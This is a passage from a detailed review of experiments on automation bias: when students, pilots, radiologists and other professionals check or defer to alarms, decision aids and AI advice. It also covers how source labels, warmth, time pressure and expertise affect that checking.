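In the second experiment, 80 new students could interrupt their orders for about eight seconds to check an alarm against an image of the container, which was always correct. In the third, 60 students had to take two readings for each check, which made it longer. The fourth, with another 60 students, used the shorter check again but added the task of replacing the plant's coolant. The table shows the most common response in each group.

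| Experiment | Time for a check | 10% of alarms true | 30% and 50% true | 70% true | 90% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No check possible | Ignore | Mixed | Act | Act |
| 2 | About 8 seconds | Check | Check | Check | Act |
| 3 | About 14 seconds | Check | Check | Check | Act |
| 4 | About 8 seconds, with an extra task | Ignore | Check | Act | Act |

Being able to check alarms nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect in the second experiment. Of the 32 students in the two groups with the least believable alarms, only two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the experiment. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but on just 82% when 70% were true, because those with less reason to believe an alarm checked more often before deciding.

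Students scored four points less for a wrong decision than for a right one, whether they missed a fault or made a needless repair. In the first experiment, students with mostly unbelievable alarms completed about 75 orders in 13 minutes, so eight seconds of ordering was worth roughly 1.15 points. Under the checking rule, these figures make checking worthwhile when between about 29% and 71% of alarms are true.

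The students in the middle three groups were therefore right to check, and those in the 90% group were right to act without checking. Only the 10% group chose wrongly, because they gave up 1.15 points to check an alarm when ignoring it would have lost them 0.4 points on average. Checking would have been worthwhile only if they minded a missed fault about three times as much as its point penalty implied. Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking, though it might be a sensible habit in a real plant.

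The longer check in the third experiment took 14 seconds, enough time to earn about two points by ordering. A check therefore barely broke even when half of the alarms were true and lost points in every other group. The students checked only slightly less than those in the second experiment, and checking was still the most common response when up to 70% of the alarms were true. They seem to have been fairly insensitive to the length of a check between eight and 14 seconds, but that range is too narrow to show much about longer checks, such as walking to a gauge at the far end of a building.

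Adding another task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, students ignored most alarms when 10% were true and acted on most without looking when 70% were true. A busy supervisor may therefore stop checking even if each check is as quick as before. However, this comparison is between experiments run with different students, not between randomly assigned groups.

These results are also relevant to the idea that authority could reduce or increase checking by changing how many warnings people think are true. Students checked less when 90% of alarms were true than when 70% were, and in the fourth experiment they checked more at 30% than at 10%. But their beliefs were roughly accurate, so the experiments can't show what happens when someone believes 90% of warnings are true but only 30% are.

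Students also sometimes checked when there was no alarm. In the second experiment, they checked almost no green lights when 98% of these were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. In the busier fourth experiment, they checked only about 9% when 93% were correct. Skitka's students had been much worse at noticing what their aid missed. In their flight task, no message appeared when the aid missed something, whereas here a green light appeared for each container and gave people an occasion to check.

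### Recording what people look at

Skitka inferred from the questionnaires that people had not looked at the gauges, but other experiments recorded where people looked. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 65 engineering students did a flight simulation while a camera tracked their eyes. One of their three tasks was to watch four gauges for malfunctions. Most of the students had an alarm that caught between 69% and 94% of the malfunctions, depending on the group, and the rest had no alarm.

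Students with the two best alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges, while those with the worst alarm eventually looked at them about as much as students with no alarm. This roughly matches the checking rule, since there is less to gain from watching the gauges when the alarm misses few malfunctions. Students with the best alarm found about half of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the worst found three-quarters. The difference could be due to chance, because the best alarm missed one malfunction in each ten-minute block.

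Eye movements are an imperfect record of checking because the alarm did not say which gauge was at fault, so students had to look at the gauges to respond to a correct alarm as well as to check it. The alarms in Onnasch and colleagues' experiment differed only in how many faults they missed, so the experiment cannot show how people check warnings that may be false.

The Berlin group's other method used a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, in which an automated aid reports a fault, names its cause and suggests a repair. The readings that could confirm the diagnosis are hidden, and a participant has to click on each one to see it for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four particular readings to verify, so the researchers can see whether a participant has opened all, some or none of them.

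Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, summarise two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues that used this simulation. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants accepted it in one study and 75% in the other. Most of those who accepted it had not opened all the readings they needed, and they had tended to skip readings on earlier, correct diagnoses too. A minority had opened everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. These results support Skitka's view that people who follow wrong advice mostly do so because they haven't looked, and they support it better than the questionnaires do, because participants had to find the information themselves.

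People who had never seen the aid fail during training were more inclined to skip readings. Manzey and colleagues similarly found in their own second experiment that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. A supervisor whose leak detector has never given a false warning may therefore be the least likely to read the gauge when it first gives one.

The 2012 experiments also complicate Skitka's distinction between not looking and not believing. Some people checked only part of the evidence, and some saw the contradiction but sided with the aid. Others opened the right readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". In a log of clicks, this last group would appear to have checked. Showing them the gauge again would probably not help, but asking them to write down the reading might.

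It is doubtful that giving an aid more formal power automatically makes people check it less. In their first experiment, with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended repairs and one that carried out the whole repair once the student had confirmed it. Automation bias did not depend on how much the aid did, although the researchers had expected more automation to lead to less checking. In earlier work by Lorenz and colleagues, people spent more time checking an aid that would act unless they vetoed it than one that only gave recommendations, but the two groups were under different time pressure, which may explain the result.

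### Students and small stakes

The students in Skitka's experiment took part for course credit, and pressing the wrong button harmed nobody. People with more to lose might check more. But experience and responsibility do not reliably make people check. In one simulator study, nearly all of the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today.

Manzey's students could earn a bonus, so their choices had some consequences, but Manzey and colleagues point out that acting on an alarm took a single click. In a real plant, it usually takes a lot of work. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily people act on believable alarms without checking. Checking also always showed correctly whether an alarm was true, and it is unclear whether people would check as often if the image of the container were sometimes wrong.

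The experiments also differ from workplaces in how long people use the system and how often it fails. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in little over an hour, while a good warehouse detector might give one false warning a year. People in the experiments had frequent chances to learn that the system was fallible, which should have made them more careful than someone who has watched a detector work perfectly for months. They also had no time to grow tired of it.

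The students also had no job at risk. If supervisors defer to a system mainly because they fear the consequences of contradicting it, experiments like these will underestimate how often supervisors defer.

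## Experiments that vary the advisor's apparent authority

To test whether a more authoritative aid misleads people more often, researchers give two groups identical advice, including the same mistakes, but tell each group that it comes from a different source. If they assign people to the groups at random, any difference in behaviour beyond chance must come from the source label. Skitka's flight task couldn't test this because the students all had the same aid.

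In the warehouse, half of the supervisors might get the ammonia message from "the leak-detection AI" and half from "the engineer on call". The researchers would count how many evacuated and how many read the gauge first. Eye-tracking data in *Label Effects* (2026) showed that people relied heavily on such labels when judging trust.

If researchers tell participants how accurate the advisor is, as in Skitka's questionnaires, the advisor's label can't change participants' estimate of its accuracy. If they don't, they can't tell whether someone follows the AI because she expects it to be right or because she is reluctant to contradict it. Labeling an advisor as an AI rather than a human can also raise one kind of authority while lowering another. For example, a supervisor may think an AI is better than an engineer at detecting leaks but less entitled to order an evacuation.

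### The same advice from a person or an AI

In *Do as AI say*, an early medical study, Gaube and colleagues (2021) showed 265 doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, but doctors from other specialties did not. Wrong advice made the diagnoses less accurate under either label.

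Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, used an easier task with 295 people recruited online. Each person judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI for one group and from humans for the other. Half of the predictions were wrong. On average, people agreed with 48.4 of the 80 predictions under the AI label and 46.9 under the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 40 wrong predictions, the averages were 17.9 and 16.7, so the AI label raised agreement with wrong advice by about three percentage points. Judging by the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to about seven points.

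Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and only 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. But people can often recognise a synthetic face without help. An earlier group without guidance was 67% accurate, and people that accurate would agree by coincidence with about 27 of the right predictions and 13 of the wrong ones. By this estimate, the guidance added about four agreements to each set of 40. It swayed people about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, so they don't seem to have used it very strategically.

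The experiment measured only agreement. All the evidence was in the face itself, so participants had nothing else to consult.

In a doctoral dissertation on moral advice, Wolff also found that AI and human advice had comparable influence. Participants considered nine dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Advice to follow a moral rule moved their choices towards the rule, while advice to bring about the best outcome had little effect. These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the finding concerns persuasion and can't show whether people catch an advisor's mistakes.

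*Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) summarises two older findings that lead to opposite expectations about such comparisons. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described algorithm aversion, the tendency to penalise an algorithm more harshly than a human after seeing it make a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) described algorithm appreciation, a preference for algorithmic judgment, for example when people expect it to be more accurate or less biased.

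The two are compatible because aversion depends on having seen a mistake. A new supervisor may expect the leak detector to outperform any engineer and then, after ten false warnings, trust it less than she would trust an engineer with the same record. A half-hour experiment that never reveals which advice was wrong is more likely to detect her initial confidence than her later aversion.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that an AI influenced people more than human advisors did. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. Human advisors with an incentive to persuade also changed people's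 choices, but significantly less.

The worse fund was designed to be worse, so people who chose it on the chatbot's advice made something close to a commission error. But the result can't be attributed to the chatbot label alone, because a chatbot may argue more fluently or at greater length than a person paid to give advice. It might have been just as persuasive if participants had thought it was human.

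### Institutional backing

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a preprint, compared the influence of an AI's opinion with that of institutional prestige. Its 977 participants were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. They read abstracts of scientific papers and decided which were relevant enough to include in a review. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Everyone saw some abstracts with the name of a prestigious journal, some with the name of a less prestigious journal and some with no journal name.

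The AI's appraisals biased decisions strongly and consistently in all three groups. Journal prestige had a limited effect, mainly leading people to wrongly include more irrelevant abstracts when these carried a prestigious journal's name. The experiment measured whether people included or excluded each abstract, not how carefully they read it.

The experiment shows that an explicit verdict can influence people far more than a prestigious name, and a safety warning is an explicit verdict. It doesn't show that people grant more authority to an AI than to a leading journal. The AI gave a verdict on the question participants had to answer, while the journal's name indicated only that its editors had thought the paper good, and a good paper can be irrelevant to a particular review. Because the experiment had no human advisor, it also can't separate deference to AI from a willingness to take advice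 from any source. A fairer comparison would attribute the same recommendation to the AI for some participants and to an experienced reviewer for others.

Jonaityte's design comes closer to a pure test of institutional backing. Participants all see the same digital recommendation and then divide a portfolio between cash, bonds and shares. Half are told that the recommendation comes from a bank and half that it comes from an independent provider. The main outcome is how far their portfolio departs from the recommendation. The results in a draft dated February 2026 are not evidence for or against an effect, because the abstract describes them as simulated placeholders for testing the workflow. They show no detectable effect of the advisor's identity in a sample of 403.

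Greubel and colleagues also presented their chatbot as provided by a bank and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. The chatbot was as influential as before. The bank's name may have made no difference, or it may have added some authority while the disclosure removed a similar amount. Separating these explanations would require a group that saw the bank's name without the disclosure.

### Disaster warnings

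Very few experiments put different source labels on safety warnings. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with a total of 599 residents of China. Government warnings earned more trust than AI warnings. When both sources gave the same message, trust rose further, and so did people's intentions to protect themselves. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow whichever warned of greater danger. The researchers attribute this partly to anticipated regret, in which people imagine how they would feel if they ignored the warning and disaster struck.

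Following the more alarming warning can be sensible when missing a danger would be bad enough. Students who answered Skitka's questionnaire about a nuclear power plant tended to choose a shutdown whichever source recommended it.

A difference in trust may not change what people do. Suppose someone with no way to check warnings thinks a government warning is 40% likely to be true and an AI warning 10% likely. If ignoring a real danger is a hundred times as bad as evacuating for nothing, she should leave on either warning, because leaving is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. If she has a gauge to read and the losses are those in the leak example, she should check both warnings. Higher trust in the government would reduce her checking only if it raised her estimate of the chance of danger above 90%.

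Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior*, surveyed 619 people in China about preparing for disasters after warnings from an AI, from experts or from both. Each kind of warning affected preparedness, but the effect of the combined warning was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Bian and colleagues attribute this to information fatigue. A simpler possible explanation is that the two sources persuaded many of the same people, since someone who has already decided to prepare because of the experts can't be persuaded again by the AI. The finding is compatible with the other Chinese study, in which agreement between the sources increased trust, because two sources can be more convincing than one without being twice as convincing.

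*To Run or Not to Run*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes a design in which 420 people from a disaster-prone community see a hurricane alert on a simulated social media feed. The alert comes from either an AI or a human, and half of the alerts from each source give a shelter address that locals should easily recognise as wrong. The researchers expected people to find the AI less credible than the human and to lose more trust in it after a mistake. The design could show who follows an alert that contradicts what they already know, but it measures what people intend to do, not whether they look anything up.

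The participants in all of these studies are members of the public, who have no duty to check warnings and usually have no gauge, whereas a warehouse supervisor has both. The Chinese studies measured trust, intentions and preparedness, so they provide little evidence about whether a more authoritative source would stop a supervisor from reading her gauge.

In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided participants to a meeting room, and for half of them it made obvious mistakes on the way. The room later filled with artificial smoke and an alarm sounded. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier, although they could have left the way they came in.

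The experiment involved no human guide, so it can't show that fewer people would have followed a person in a high-visibility vest, though it is often cited as proof that people treat robots as authorities. Participants may also have suspected that the emergency was staged, or assumed that a building's robot would know of exits that they didn't. The experiment is still useful evidence that one visible failure isn't always enough to make people avoid a machine.

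### Confidence and tone

Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI output may sound more confident than it should partly because it usually lacks the hesitations and rephrasing that people use to judge how sure a speaker is.

Some chatbots now display their confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an interview study of such indicators, several participants used them to decide when to check an answer. This is reasonable if the indicator is accurate. But one participant thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer. If a warehouse supervisor reads "leak, high confidence" this way, she may skip the gauge because she thinks the system has already checked it. People may not behave as they described in the interviews.

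Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice factual questions, with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants had a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis and began with "Amazing question!" Each page had a web search button, and a browser extension logged the sites participants visited. Participants earned an extra £0.10 for each right answer.

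People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. For someone with average scores on the other measures, the estimated rate rose from roughly 35% to 53%. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large, but both it and the effect over all answers just missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore probably made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

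Warmth had no significant effect on whether people visited other sites, but the estimate is very imprecise. The warm chatbot could have cut the odds of visiting an ordinary website to a tenth or tripled them. The result therefore gives little support to Skitka and colleagues' view that such influences matter mostly after people have seen the evidence.

Trust in chatbots was much more clearly linked to checking. People who trusted them more were less likely to visit ordinary websites or consult another AI, which is evidence against the view that trust in a machine has little to do with checking its answers. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so people might have reported less of it because they had just caught the chatbot making several mistakes. People also visited ordinary websites more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they rated the difficulty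 after answering, so this finding has the same problem.

Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. They were about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one, which isn't surprising, since nothing on the screen showed which answers were wrong.

Consulting a second AI was associated with more right answers overall, but visiting ordinary websites was not. Yazan and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which sources conflict, so someone could search carefully and still get the wrong answer. The warehouse supervisor's gauge is much easier to interpret than a page of search results.

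A chatbot that sounds warm may not sound authoritative. Participants also rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment closer to the question of authority, in which Kim and colleagues (2024) varied how an AI expressed uncertainty about medical questions and let participants consult other sources. People with access to the AI checked less than people without it and gave fewer correct answers. Kim and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of whether they had checked, which Yazan and colleagues consider unreliable.

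### Deference or distrust

Some evidence suggests that people defer to AI as an authority, and some suggests that they trust it less than they trust humans. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two studies, on health and money, in which people strongly preferred advice from human experts. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* reports that when a chocolate company's product had made customers ill, people found the company's statement about it less credible from an AI than from a human spokesperson. The table includes these and the other comparisons of AI with a human or official source.

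| Study | AI compared with | Measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson and colleagues | Unspecified humans | Judgments of faces | About equal |
| Wolff | Human advice | Choices in moral dilemmas | About equal |
| Greubel and colleagues | Paid human advisors | Choice of fund | AI more influential |
| Gaube and colleagues | An experienced radiologist | Diagnoses | Wrong advice harmful from both |
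| Gaube and colleagues | An experienced radiologist | Ratings of the advice | AI lower among radiologists |
| Erb Institute | Human experts | Stated preference | Humans preferred |
| *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* | Government | Stated trust | Government trusted more |
| PsyPost | A company spokesperson | Rated credibility | Human more credible |

People followed AI advice at least as often as human advice in experiments that recorded their choices, but rated it lower in experiments that asked for their opinions. Some of the difference may therefore come from what the researchers measured. Gaube and colleagues' experiment is the best support for this because it measured both in the same doctors. Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, yet wrong advice harmed diagnoses under either label. Similarly, a supervisor who says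 in a survey that she doesn't trust a leak detector may still evacuate whenever it gives a warning.

But the measure can't be the whole explanation. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others). The meta-analysis separates people who evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and it reports a strong "human superiority effect". A handful of experiments in which AI had equal or greater influence should not outweigh that result. However, it is unclear how many of the pooled decisions had real consequences, and people may choose differently when they only imagine deciding.

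The kind of task does not fully explain the conflicting results, because both sets of findings include financial advice. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot outdid human advisors on a choice of funds, while the people in the Erb Institute's account preferred human experts for both financial and health advice. The researchers in that account defined AI as an advanced computer system that could make recommendations or decisions without human supervision. Many people might be wary of that description and still be easily persuaded by a chatbot that answers their questions.

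Higher stakes may make people prefer humans. The preference for human experts appeared stronger for health care, and the disaster study also involved a serious danger. But neither study exposed participants to the danger. Of the two experiments with known payments, one paid £5 regardless of performance and the other paid £0.10 for each right answer. To show that stakes matter, researchers would need to vary them while keeping the task and the sources the same.

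The type of authority seems to me the wrong thing to leave out of these comparisons, and most of them do leave it out.

 

People may believe that a government has better information than an AI. A government is also answerable for what it announces and can often order an evacuation. An AI that warns under its own name has at most the first of these advantages. People may therefore trust AI disaster warnings less because no institution backs them, rather than because they doubt that the AI can predict a flood. Researchers could test this by having the government issue both warnings and telling participants that an AI produced one of them.

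That version would also be closer to most workplaces. The warehouse supervisor's employer bought the leak detector, installed it and told her to respond to it, so she doesn't have to choose between a machine and an institution. Experiments that set AI against official sources may therefore underestimate how much authority a workplace system has. None of the experiments in the table gave the advisor's owner power to punish people for contradicting it, so they can't show how much fear of a reprimand would add to that authority.

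Differences between people may matter as much as differences between sources. Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, found that trust in automation was a primary factor in whether people granted authority to an AI, and that moral attitudes affected deference on ethically sensitive questions. Pearson and colleagues found that, among participants given AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. They found no significant link among participants given human guidance, but they analysed the two groups separately, so the link may not really differ between them.

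If some people defer to AI and others distrust it, an experiment can find that labeling advice as coming from an AI has no average effect, even though the label affects nearly everyone. For example, one night supervisor at a warehouse might evacuate on every message from an AI detector and another might ignore them all, without either reading the gauge.

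## Trials with pilots and doctors

Airline pilots and doctors have advantages over the students in the laboratory experiments. They know which other instruments or signs to consult, can often tell when a reading makes no sense, and do work in which a mistake can kill someone. But they have spent years using systems that are nearly always right, which could make them check less. Researchers have tested both professions, usually by planting mistakes in simulated cockpit messages or in the output of a diagnostic aid.

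### A false engine fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a simulator study of professional pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens show most of the flight information. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the crew-alerting system signalled an engine fire, but no other indicator showed one. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

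Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots thought that shutting down an engine was riskier than leaving it running when nothing except the warning pointed to a fire. This makes the shutdown hard to defend under the checking rule, which could justify acting on an unchecked warning if a real fire were much more dangerous than flying on with one engine fewer. The pilots gave their answers after the flight, when some may already have realised that the message was false. But they had heard about the other indicators before take-off, so they did not make the mistake because they didn't know what to check.

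Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may explain some of the shutdowns. A pilot who has not been following events closely may find it easier to believe that he has missed something than that the system is faulty. If so, expertise offers little protection while the automation is flying the aircraft, because the pilot has the skill to judge the warning but has lost track of the flight.

The false-fire study had no comparison group with less automation, but Aviation Today reports a separate study by other researchers that did. In that study, 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment. The magazine presents the shutdowns as errors. If that is right, the equipment made a large difference among people with similar training.

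### Remembering signs that were not there

In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) writes that the pilots also "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, though none of those indicators had been present. Mosier and her colleagues call this phantom memory.

A phantom memory could form in two ways. A pilot who expects a fire may glance at the instruments and see what he expects, much like the participants in Manzey's experiments who looked at information without taking it in. Or he may not look at all and later falsely remember signs that would have made his decision reasonable.

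Mosier argues that experience can make pilots more prone to phantom memories, because it teaches them which signs usually occur together. A pilot who knows that a fire alert usually comes with other signs may remember seeing those signs even when they were absent. This is plausible, but the studies she cites can't show it because they do not compare experienced pilots with novices.

In a second study, published in 2001, Mosier and colleagues tested one-person and two-person crews and again found phantom memories. Two crews left the engine running, and both knew that no other indicator had shown a fire. This is consistent with the idea that noticing the missing signs prevents the error, but two crews are too few to prove it.

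Asking people whether they checked a warning is risky because they can have phantom memories of evidence that supported it. If the warehouse supervisor evacuates for a leak that never happened, she may sincerely recall that the pressure gauge had dropped. Only a recording of the gauge and of her movements would show otherwise. This supports Yazan and colleagues' doubts about participants' own reports of checking.

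### Feeling accountable

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also varied how accountable they held pilots for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, their later analysis of the same pilots found that those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues, and made fewer errors.

The comparison does not establish that airlines should make pilots feel accountable, because the pilots sorted themselves into the two groups. Conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more, with neither causing the other. Someone who has just caught an error may also describe himself as more accountable than he felt before.

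Accountability may still help despite the null result, because airline pilots already answer to their employer, the regulator and their passengers, and a further demand from a researcher may add little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the conditions that appear to affect the size and persistence of automation bias. The pilots' answers also resemble those of Skitka's students. Those students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong directives. Both findings fit the idea that people check less when they feel that responsibility has moved to the system, but both are correlations.

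### When there is little time

Pilots can respond well to contradictory evidence once they have noticed it. Mosier describes a 2007 experiment in which pilots diagnosed problems from cockpit indicators that sometimes conflicted. When they did, pilots took longer, consulted more information and double-checked more of it. But time pressure made pilots search much less thoroughly, miss relevant information and diagnose problems less accurately, and its effect was worse when the indicators conflicted.

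Time pressure had a different effect on pathologists. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes an experiment in which Rosbach and colleagues asked them to estimate the percentage of tumour cells. It reports that time pressure did not change how often they dropped a correct judgment for wrong AI advice. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors more severe, because hurried estimates were closer to the AI's wrong figure. Pathologists dropped a correct judgment in only 38 cases, which may have been too few to reveal a change in frequency.

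The tasks may also explain the difference. Pilots had to search for the evidence, so hurrying them reduced what they found. Each pathologist had the sample on the screen and had already made an estimate before seeing the AI's, so they had little searching to rush. A warehouse supervisor who has to walk to her gauge is more like the pilots.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The clearest comparison of experts with different levels of experience is the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A simulated AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility. Of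 the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Moderately experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions little better than the least experienced ones. The most experienced readers did much better, but still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. All of these readers had the evidence in front of them throughout, unlike a pilot who never looks at the fire indicators. Some may still have examined the image less closely after seeing the suggestion, but their ratings alone can't show whether they did.

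There were no readings without a suggestion, so the differences in the table combine any gain in accuracy from right suggestions with any loss from wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists would normally do better than beginners on their own, but the scores in the first column are nearly equal, so right suggestions probably lifted the beginners almost to the experts' level.

If that is correct, inexperienced readers relied more on the suggestions, whether right or wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found something similar for blood diseases. When researchers gave physicians a list of possible diagnoses from a language model, the less experienced physicians improved significantly and the specialists did not. Biased output from the model greatly reduced the improvement. The models were about as accurate as physicians, so specialists may have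 had little to gain from them.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people are more likely to defer as the output becomes harder to verify. Expertise therefore seems to help, at least because a specialist can verify an answer that a trainee can't. It is less clear that experts are good at telling right advice from wrong, because someone who paid less attention to all advice would also follow fewer wrong suggestions, but would lose some of the benefit of the right ones.

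### False warnings and missed dangers

A mammogram rating can be too alarming or too reassuring, and the figures above include both kinds of error. Each requires a different check, as in Skitka's flight task, where a wrong directive showed students where to look. A radiologist can examine a spot that the software has marked, but to find a cancer it has missed, she has to search the whole image without its help.

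Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate wrong advice from an aid with automation bias in the person receiving it, and missing advice with complacency. Their experiment looks at each when an aid first fails after a run of correct performance.

Professionals can also miss problems when an automated advisor fails to flag them. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with automated support than without it, and Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found the same for air traffic controllers detecting conflicts between aircraft. In radiology, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites evidence that incorrect prompts from computer-aided detection software made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly on their own. The prompts seem to have changed where the readers looked or how they interpreted what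 they saw.

One possible remedy for wrong advice is selective prediction, in which the system gives no prediction when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall but increased false negatives, in which the clinician missed a condition that was present. Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as mild reassurance, or they may have done worse without help. A warehouse detector that gave no warning about doubtful leaks could have the same drawback, so its owner would be wrong to judge the change only by the fall in needless evacuations.

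### Setting the harm against the gain

AI advice can make doctors more accurate overall even if wrong advice does a lot of damage in individual cases. The review of medical education describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. For someone who is right half of the time, multiplying the odds by ten would raise accuracy to about 91%.

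Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is wrong. Let R be a person's accuracy with right advice, W the accuracy with wrong advice and U the accuracy with none. Advice helps on average as long as the share of it that is wrong stays below:

(R − U) / (R − W)

The mammogram study gives R and W but not U. Suppose, for illustration, that inexperienced readers would rate 60% of mammograms correctly without help and very experienced readers 75%. The advice would then help the inexperienced readers on average if less than about 33% of it was wrong, but the very experienced readers only if less than about 20% was, because they have less to gain. In the set of 40 mammograms that included mistaken suggestions, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, which on these assumptions would have slightly helped the inexperienced readers and harmed the very experienced ones.

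The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital that considered one missed cancer worse than several unnecessary follow-up tests would need to give missed cancers more weight.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives a better idea of the balance when errors are rare. In this trial, pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI system, in a randomly assigned order. The system made its own mistakes, and 120 of its 5,264 displayed predictions (2.3%) were wrong. With AI, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high, which would take someone from 80% correct to about 91%.

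Accuracy fell with AI in 32 of the 5,264 readings, or 0.6%. Only 12 of these, 0.2% of all readings, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Some of the other 20 may reflect ordinary inconsistency, since people sometimes give different answers when they read the same sample twice. The 12 cases amount to one for every ten wrong predictions. Pathologists may have accepted wrong predictions more often than that, because the definition excludes cases where they would have been wrong without AI.

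Seeing the same samples twice could have inflated the improvement, but the pathologists who began with AI also outperformed those who began without it, by a similar margin. The trial is good evidence that an accurate system can help professionals far more often than it misleads them. It doesn't show what would happen with a less accurate system, or at a hospital with samples unlike those in the trial.

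### Doctors who don't follow good advice

In other trials, doctors made too little use of a capable system. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians (26 attending physicians and 24 residents) had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One part of the trial compared physicians who had only conventional resources with physicians who could also use a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Times were also similar, at 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it.

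On its own, the model scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had access to it therefore gained only about an eighth of what they could have gained by submitting its answers. A tendency to defer to machines can't explain such a small gain. But access to a language model differs from a warning because the physicians could choose whether and how to use the model, while a cockpit message or a suggested mammogram rating is a verdict that the person has to accept or reject.

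*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. Goh and colleagues (2025) found that physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) had AI give either a first or a second opinion, and both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Physicians with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone in either trial.

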